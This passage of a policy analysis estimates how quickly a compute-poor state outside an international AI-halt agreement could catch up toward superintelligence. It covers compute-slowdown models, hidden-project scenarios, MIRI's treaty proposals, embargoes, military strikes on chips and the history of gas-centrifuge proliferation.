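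In the simulations, the slowdown is between 5.2 and 6, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. It drops to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a company's coding. The interval is wide mainly because the current pace of software improvement is uncertain. The developers estimated z, the other important number, by polling AI researchers.

### Smaller stocks of chips

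The earlier estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests that one leading company has roughly a million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that is still a large amount, about 100,000. The table applies the exponent behind the sixfold result to larger cuts. The July analysis assumed a constant exponent only for cuts of about tenfold, so this extrapolation goes beyond it.

| State's research compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of the leading company's | How many times as long progress takes | Same calculation from the ends of the 80% interval |
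|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | a tenth | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 10,000 | a hundredth | 36 | 12 to 64 |
| 1,000 | a thousandth | about 220 | 43 to 510 |

The last row is too far from anything researchers have studied to be a forecast. Researchers with a thousand chips would look for ideas that take little compute to test, rather than simply run a leading company's programme at a thousandth of the scale. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists a shift to less compute-intensive research among the things its model leaves out.

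Other simplifications make the estimates too short. The July analysis treats training as a single endless run, so the company never has to train a new model from scratch. Some new methods would require starting over, which would delay a project with few chips much more. The simulated company also keeps its own best model, while a state outside an agreement would start from an open-weight model that was probably several months behind.

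The model's developers say only some of its settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, trusts its estimate of when AI will automate coding more than its estimate of the pace of progress afterward. The sixfold result comes mostly from that later period.

### Why the two calculations differ so much

According to the first table, a state closes a 100-fold gap in 4.2 years if the compute required falls threefold each year. According to the slowdown model, a state with a hundredth of the compute takes 36 times as long as a leading company to make the same progress. The results differ so much because the state gets help in the first calculation but works alone in the second.

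Suppose a leading company could reach a new capability in one year with the compute it already has. In an open race, its methods then spread, and a state with a hundredth of its compute reaches the same capability about four years later, or about five years from the start. If the company halts before reaching the capability, the state has to work out the methods itself, which would take 36 years according to the extrapolated formula.

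The closing-time formula therefore suits a capability that somebody has already reached, as long as knowledge of how to reach it keeps spreading. After a halt, it would give the best case for an outside state. The slowdown model suits a capability that nobody has reached, including superintelligence. Many real cases would fall in between. For example, a state trying to match the leaders' last unreleased model would know the capability was possible but would have to work out for itself how to reach it.

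Even a state with as much compute as a leader would not keep up the past pace of algorithmic progress if its stock of chips stopped growing. Like the July analysis, Whitfill and colleagues use a law of research from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same law to whether software progress could speed up by itself. In Whitfill and colleagues' version, experiment compute is the only input to research. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so algorithms improve at a steady rate only while experiment compute grows. If experiment compute grows half as fast, the rate of progress eventually halves too.

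They applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. On the old trend, AI would succeed half the time by 2029 at tasks that take a skilled person a month. With slower compute growth, this would happen in 2033. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend.

A state under embargo would be worse off, since its experiment compute might not grow at all. The same law then replaces the closing-time formula with

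years = (gap^b − 1) ÷ (b × starting growth rate)

where the starting growth rate is ln 3 if the compute needed is falling threefold a year at the beginning. If the state also has k times less experiment compute than the leaders had, the result is k^z times as long. The table uses the values from the earlier example, z = 0.65 and b = 0.5, for a state that is 100-fold short of the training compute it needs.

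| Research available to the state | Starting from 3× a year | Starting from 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world's, at an unchanging pace | 4 years | 2 years |
| As much experiment compute as the leaders, with no further growth | 16 years | 8 years |
| A tenth as much | 73 years | 35 years |
| A hundredth as much | 330 years | 160 years |

The law describes smooth progress, does not account for a discovery like the Transformer, and assumes that nothing leaks from the leaders, so the longest times are not predictions. The times also depend heavily on b, which nobody has measured well. The 16 years in the second row would become 9 if b were 0.3 and 44 if it were 0.8. But across a wide range of plausible values, a state working alone with few chips would progress much more slowly than past trends suggest.

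Simulations with the AI Futures Model also show that the delay from ending compute growth depends heavily on when growth ends. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI can do all of a company's coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, this moves to 2039, making the wait about four times as long. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because by then companies have far more chips and better software. Even with the later stop, getting from that point to superintelligence takes about four years instead of 16 months.

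These simulations stop the leaders' compute from growing but let them keep what they have. A compute-poor state would face the same limit on growth and would also start with far fewer chips.

### A hidden project with half a million chips

The most detailed estimate for a project short of compute concerns cheating inside an agreement. *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, which AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They inspect each other's data centres, but either could have hidden some chips beforehand.

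According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI systems could start improving themselves rapidly. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

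One of the scenario's authors attributes the slow progress to the hidden project's small share of compute. In this branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the project has about a two-hundredth of the world's research compute. Hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents is not implausible, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought somewhat more than that into China through 2025.

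The slowdown formula's results are broadly compatible with the scenario's. If the largest company had a fifth of the world's research compute, and the hidden project had a fortieth as much as that company, work that would take the company a year would take the project about 18 years. The scenario's estimate could well be lower because, under Plan A, companies publish their research and the hidden project gets new algorithms as soon as anyone discovers them.

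For this reason, the scenario allows compute to grow but limits algorithmic progress. It also steers companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of practice tasks or methods that work only with very many chips. A reader objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform enough operations to match more than a million human brains, and asked what would stop the project from finding the forbidden algorithms itself. The agreement alone wouldn't stop it, so the estimate relies on such research being slow. Members of the scenario team had different intuitions about hidden projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

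Unlike the hidden project, a state that never joined wouldn't have to hide its chips from inspectors, though the coalition might attack the chips if it learned of a dangerous project. A small state with a thousand H100s would have a five-hundredth as many chips as the hidden project, which can also draw on China's large pool of AI researchers. If half a million chips aren't enough to build superintelligence within a decade, a thousand almost certainly aren't either, unless somebody finds a method that needs far less compute.

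The time needed also depends on how capable AI is when the agreement begins. Plan A begins about a year before AI can do all of a company's coding, so its hidden project starts with very capable AI systems. Plan A describes hidden projects as less worrying if the agreement began earlier. By the same reasoning, if a halt began sooner, a state outside it would have further to go.

### MIRI's "many years" and "couple of years"

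MIRI has published two estimates that seem to conflict. In its post about states outside the agreement, MIRI says a compute-poor state would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. But Scher and colleagues write that the next closest actor would undo an agreement between the United States and China that lacked global enforcement, "likely in a couple of years". They base this on Artificial Analysis's comparison of the best models from different countries.

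The estimate of a couple of years is for the strongest country outside the United States and China, if nobody stops it from buying chips or hiring researchers. The estimate of many years is for a state that has few chips and is under an embargo, with the coalition's researchers forbidden to help it.

The two estimates also seem to have different endpoints. Scher and colleagues make the comparison just after saying that a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in six months, so their couple of years is most naturally read as the time needed to reach the level where the two countries stopped. They add that it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The post is about a state that would have to do its own research to get past that level.

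By the closing-time formula, enforcement could add years to the time a state needs to catch up. Suppose the next closest actor could increase its training compute 4.5-fold a year, as the leading companies have done, while better algorithms cut the compute it needed threefold a year. The gap would shrink 13.5-fold a year, so the actor would close a gap of about 180-fold in two years. If it could add no new chips, closing the same gap would take 4.7 years. If its algorithms also improved at only a sixth of the world's pace, because little outside research reached it, closing the gap would take 28 years.

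Both of MIRI's statements can therefore be true. The longer estimate, "many years," is well supported only for a state that has to make most of the discoveries itself, so it depends on the coalition's enforcement as well as on the state's lack of compute. A state that could still read new research from abroad might need only a few years to match an existing model, even if it couldn't buy any chips.

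### What changes the answer most

In the baseline for the next table, the compute gap is 1,000-fold, the compute needed falls threefold each year, and the stock of chips stays constant. Each row changes one of these assumptions.

| Change | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| The gap is ten times larger | 8.4 |
| The gap is ten times smaller | 4.2 |
| The state's compute grows 1.49-fold a year, in line with the world's chip performance per dollar | 4.6 |
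| A tenth of the chips fail each year | 7.0 |
| One discovery cuts the compute needed tenfold | 4.2 |
| The compute needed falls 20-fold a year | 2.3 |
| The state manages half the world's pace (1.7-fold a year) | 12.6 |
| The state manages a sixth of the world's pace (1.2-fold a year) | 38 |

The pace of progress matters by far the most. Halving it doubles the time a state needs, while doubling the state's stock of chips saves less than eight months at the world's pace. This helps the coalition if outside states really are isolated, but a leak can then matter more than a shipment of chips. A leaked method that cuts the compute needed tenfold saves a state two years at the world's pace and almost thirteen at a sixth of that pace.

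More chips would also speed up the state's research, an effect not included in the table. With z at 0.65, doubling the state's experiment compute makes research about 57% faster at first. An isolated state may therefore gain more from using extra chips for experiments than for the final run.

A small state could also draw on research by other outsiders. If China stayed out and its companies kept publishing their methods, the small state could follow them at close to the past pace, even with few chips of its own. A handful of small states sharing their results would help each other much less, because their combined compute for experiments would still be tiny compared with a leading company's.

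The least certain input is how much AI systems could contribute to a compute-poor state's research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI labour. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, and progress can then continue on a fixed stock of chips as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. AI systems that do research could supply that growth.

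The AI Futures Model also allows for AI systems that get better at choosing experiments. If their judgement improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with the same number of chips. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, this happens in 38% of simulations of a leading company. A state could then advance slowly for years and make the remaining progress quickly, so the time it had already taken would be a poor guide to the time left.

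## What the coalition can do, and what falling requirements do to its limits

A limit on chips protects against a capability only while the capability takes more chips than the limit allows. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents without monitoring. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, sixteen chips can do after one year what used to take 48, so the coalition would have to lower the limit to about five chips to keep the same protection. After two and a half years, the limit would have to be below one chip. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for catch-up progress, the limit would reach that point in a little over fourteen months. The ban on large training runs would have to tighten at the same rate.

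| Years after the start | Chip limit, 3× a year | Chip limit, 10× a year | Training ban (FLOP), 3× a year | Training ban (FLOP), 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 |

At the slower rate, one workstation graphics card, rated at about half an H100, would exceed the limit in just over three years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They aren't sure anyone could monitor such computers, and say doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

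The coalition might have some time before it had to lower its limits, because Scher and colleagues set them below the level they consider dangerous. Nobody knows how large that margin is, but if it is a factor of 100, it would last four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. The table assumes that research continues at its past pace. If the only new methods came from an isolated state working at a sixth of that pace, the sixteen-chip limit would take about fifteen years to fall below one chip.

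The draft lets the coalition revise its limits. The head of the treaty's technical agency could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The agency would also test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see whether the same compute was producing more capable models than before. Because these tests cover only declared models, they would not detect a discovery that a foreign laboratory kept secret.

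A lower limit is also much easier to announce than to enforce. *Introducing Plan A* suggests tracing chips outside the giant data centres through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. These records would help inspectors find AI chips, but they are of little use for finding gaming cards bought in shops. Each reduction would force more university laboratories and small companies, and eventually private individuals, to declare their hardware. All this effort would cover only party states, since governments outside the agreement could ignore the limit.

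### Why MIRI would ban research

MIRI would rather slow the fall in compute requirements than keep lowering the limits, so its draft restricts research on algorithms and chips. It also restricts research on training one model across many separate sites. If this worked well over ordinary internet connections, someone could combine dozens of sixteen-chip clusters in different buildings, and inspectors would have no large site to find.

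The ban binds only the parties, so research published elsewhere could still weaken the limits inside the coalition. If a university in a non-party state posted a method online that cut the compute needed tenfold, anyone in a party state who read it could do with 16 unmonitored chips what used to take 160. The treaty would require approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, but someone training a model in secret would ignore that rule. The United States and China have far more chips and engineers than any small outside state, so the first person to misuse a foreign discovery could well live in one of them.

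MIRI points out that a non-party state might also develop a model more capable than any available inside the coalition. If the state released it, people could run it on the coalition's own chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Such oversight may be feasible for deep learning at its present scale, but Scher and colleagues concede that a secret search for a different approach might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware.

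### Research freedom and surveillance

Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. The courts have not settled whether the US Constitution permits this. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

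A ban on AI research would affect many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and much of the field's work is already public. It would also be hard to define which research to ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a 2025 book by two members of MIRI, would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier AI, as well as all research into AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues' version covers only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it exempts applications such as drug discovery. The narrower rule would do less harm to science, but it leaves a gap, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a general-purpose one.

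Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use the treaty's monitoring of researchers and computers for authoritarian ends. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, since a handful of people who controlled a superintelligence could hold unrivalled power. That answer will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A sceptic would see decades of surveillance to prevent something that may never exist. The concern about authoritarian use also gets stronger as compute requirements fall, because inspections would eventually have to extend from data centres to private homes. If the coalition refuses to go that far, as Scher and colleagues would prefer, its protection depends on the research ban working.

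### Keeping chips and people inside

Under the coalition's export controls, parties would need authorisation to sell a non-party state any chip made with a 28 nm or finer process, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops as well as AI chips. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in the coalition's data centres under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could end both this and outsiders' access to its models.

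Smuggling is the embargo's obvious weakness, since a small state would need only a tiny fraction of the chips that smugglers have already brought into China. If requirements fall threefold each year, a project that needs 1,000 chips this year will need about 330 next year and 110 the year after, so the coalition would have to catch ever smaller shipments. A coalition that included China would at least remove the largest customer for smuggled chips and gain its help in policing the rest. Even an embargo that let some chips through could hold a small state to thousands of chips instead of hundreds of thousands, which would greatly slow its research.

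People are harder to embargo, so the draft would forbid citizens of party states to fund, teach, host or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban, and it proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each per year would cost $5 billion annually, a tenth of what OpenAI alone committed to compute for 2026.

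Money would not stop a researcher from leaving if they wanted to build superintelligence out of conviction, and the threat of arrest would do little to deter someone who never intended to return. A rich non-party state could offer citizenship as well as a salary. MIRI admits that even a few such people could make a disproportionate difference. They would be most dangerous in the first years, while their knowledge of unpublished methods was still recent.

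### Secrecy about algorithms

A coalition that kept developing AI slowly would have to decide what kind of progress to allow. Plan A favours more compute over better algorithms, which outsiders could copy.

Forethought's Tom Davidson objects that this policy would pile up "dry tinder", according to *Plan A*, a set of suggestions for further work on the scenario. The world would accumulate a huge stock of chips that only regulation kept from capabilities research, and companies could quickly redirect them if the agreement broke down. The plan could instead limit compute and let algorithms improve, which would also be easier to enforce. But better algorithms are what a state with little compute needs, so this change would make outsiders more dangerous even as it reduced the danger from the coalition's own members.

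MIRI would restrict both, though it would leave existing chips in use. A coalition could go further and dismantle much of the chip industry. However, one participant in the debate over Plan A pointed out that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might confer a large strategic advantage in a world without data centres, whereas it would confer little in a world full of them.

Secrecy also conflicts with verification. Under MIRI's draft, developers would show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. Plan A avoids this conflict by having companies publish their research.

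Secrecy cannot undo the publication of existing methods or stop outsiders from finding new ones. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter complained that people write as if restricting giant data centres were enough to avert extinction. Another thought a small laboratory was unlikely to reach superintelligence without massive compute, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but still called the question an important crux. Estimates of that share rely heavily on extrapolation from small experiments, so they do little to justify ignoring small laboratories.

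### Inducements and sanctions

The coalition could avoid many of these problems by persuading outside states to join. Under MIRI's proposal, members would get supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, poorer countries would get technical help, and the founding members would pay for much of the early monitoring. Under Plan A, the agreement would start with the United States and China and then expand to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising that plan, estimate that verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Cost would therefore give a small state little reason to refuse.

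These offers suit a government that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but they would do little to win over one that wants superintelligence for its own power or distrusts an Executive Council run by the United States and China. They also lose value as compute requirements fall, because a state that can run a good model on its own graphics cards needs the coalition's clusters less. MIRI also expects companies to lobby against joining, since firms outside the agreement would avoid compliance costs and could profit from more capable models.

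The sanctions MIRI proposes for states that still refuse include visa bans and a ban on importing their AI services. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so this pressure should work best on the states that matter most. The most likely holdouts are already under heavy sanctions. They have few AI chips, but they have less trade left to lose. A government that expected superintelligence to make it invulnerable might also accept years of hardship to get it.

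### What an attack would buy

If sanctions failed, the draft would let parties turn to sabotage or military force as a last resort. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not occupy the country permanently. Other parties would agree not to retaliate. But the state under attack would have made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons or an ally that has them. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to armed attacks, and training an AI model is not an armed attack.

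A model published in July 2026 estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. It combines forecasts of each country's compute with the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. The estimated delay is roughly one to five years, depending on what the attacker destroys and when.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing chips gained very little time, because the country was adding more compute each year than the year before. Destroying its chip factories gained up to nearly ten times as much time if the attack came early, but less later, when the country already had most of the chips it needed. Attacking both made late strikes more useful but hardly increased the longest delay. The most effective campaign destroyed the factories and 90% of the chips, then kept destroying 90% of the new chips every month, but no attack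 in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years.

A government could undo much of the damage by taking over the chips that survived. In the model, it gives 90% of them to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on chips and factories. After a lighter attack, the company might have more compute for research than before.

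The model assumes that the country keeps building data centres on its original schedule, whatever the cost. Investors might well refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy keeps bombing, and the delays would then be longer unless the government paid instead. The model covers only attacks on compute. It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and it uses the AI Futures Project's uncertain estimates of how fast research would go once AI systems do most of it.

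A compute-poor state under embargo would recover much more slowly, because it couldn't replace its chips. If an attack destroyed 900 of a state's 1,000 H100s, the state would need algorithms ten times as efficient to make up for the loss. Finding them could take an isolated state more than a decade, not counting the delay from having fewer chips for experiments. The attacker might also have only one or two sites to hit, compared with several dozen in the United States or China.

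But the attacker would have to find those sites. If chip requirements fell threefold each year, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need only sixteen in less than four years, and sixteen H100s fit in two servers. Attacks also can't erase a method that researchers have found and copied elsewhere. After a first attack, the government would probably disperse its project, move it into hardened buildings and put the army in charge.

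An early strike does the most good, but a mistaken war is also more likely early on, when there is the least evidence that a project is dangerous. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that inspectors never found. Evidence about a small cluster and an unpublished algorithm would probably be even harder to judge. The coalition might act too late if it waited for proof, but going to war on weak evidence could cause a catastrophe of its own.

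### What the centrifuge did to nuclear controls

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with a state that defies such an agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), built nuclear weapons and came under crippling sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty, and other states repeatedly attacked its nuclear programme. These cases show that outside pressure can penalise a state and slow its programme, but North Korea still got the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty, also built nuclear weapons. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but by MIRI's reasoning, even one state building superintelligence could kill everyone.

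A closer parallel to falling compute requirements is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope used in bombs from the heavier, more common one. The American enrichment works at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), wrote that such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

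Governments tried to control gas centrifuges from the beginning. In 1954, the American occupation authorities refused to let a German firm sell centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. But the engineer Gernot Zippe had helped the Soviet Union develop a much simpler design, and in 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired him to reproduce it in Virginia. The commission then had Union Carbide test how easily others could copy the machine. A team of no more than 15 people mastered it within 15 months, according to an account by Kemp that the National Security Archive cites. The archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports Union Carbide's conclusion that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

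Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or parts that exporters could withhold. He counts 14 countries that acquired them with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Poor organisation still held back Libya, and possibly Iraq.

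Yet most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they valued their economic and security ties more, and he concludes that governments should address the reasons states want weapons instead of relying on technology controls. But American nuclear experts have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, as the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

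The lesson for an AI coalition is that one efficient design can defeat controls built around large, conspicuous facilities, and that a single person can spread it. The history also suggests that inducements and security guarantees may matter more than export controls once a technology becomes easy to build.

The comparison with centrifuges is weakest on manufacturing. Kemp's argument depends on the centrifuge staying a 1960s design while ordinary workshops improved. Ordinary workshops can't make AI chips, so chip controls should last longer than centrifuge controls did. States that built centrifuges also knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how much uranium it took, but nobody knows what superintelligence requires.

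In other ways, AI is harder to control. A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium however good the centrifuges are, and inspectors can look for that material. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for compute. A state that copies an algorithm can also use it immediately, without a factory.

The restraint Kemp describes might not carry over to AI either. Italy and Sweden could stop at the ability to enrich uranium because making a bomb was a separate decision. A government that trains ever more capable models has no such clear stopping point, and it earns money with each step. If it came to accept MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill its builders too, it would have a stronger reason to stop than any nuclear state had. But few governments hold that view today, and a state that stayed outside the coalition would be less likely than most to hold it.
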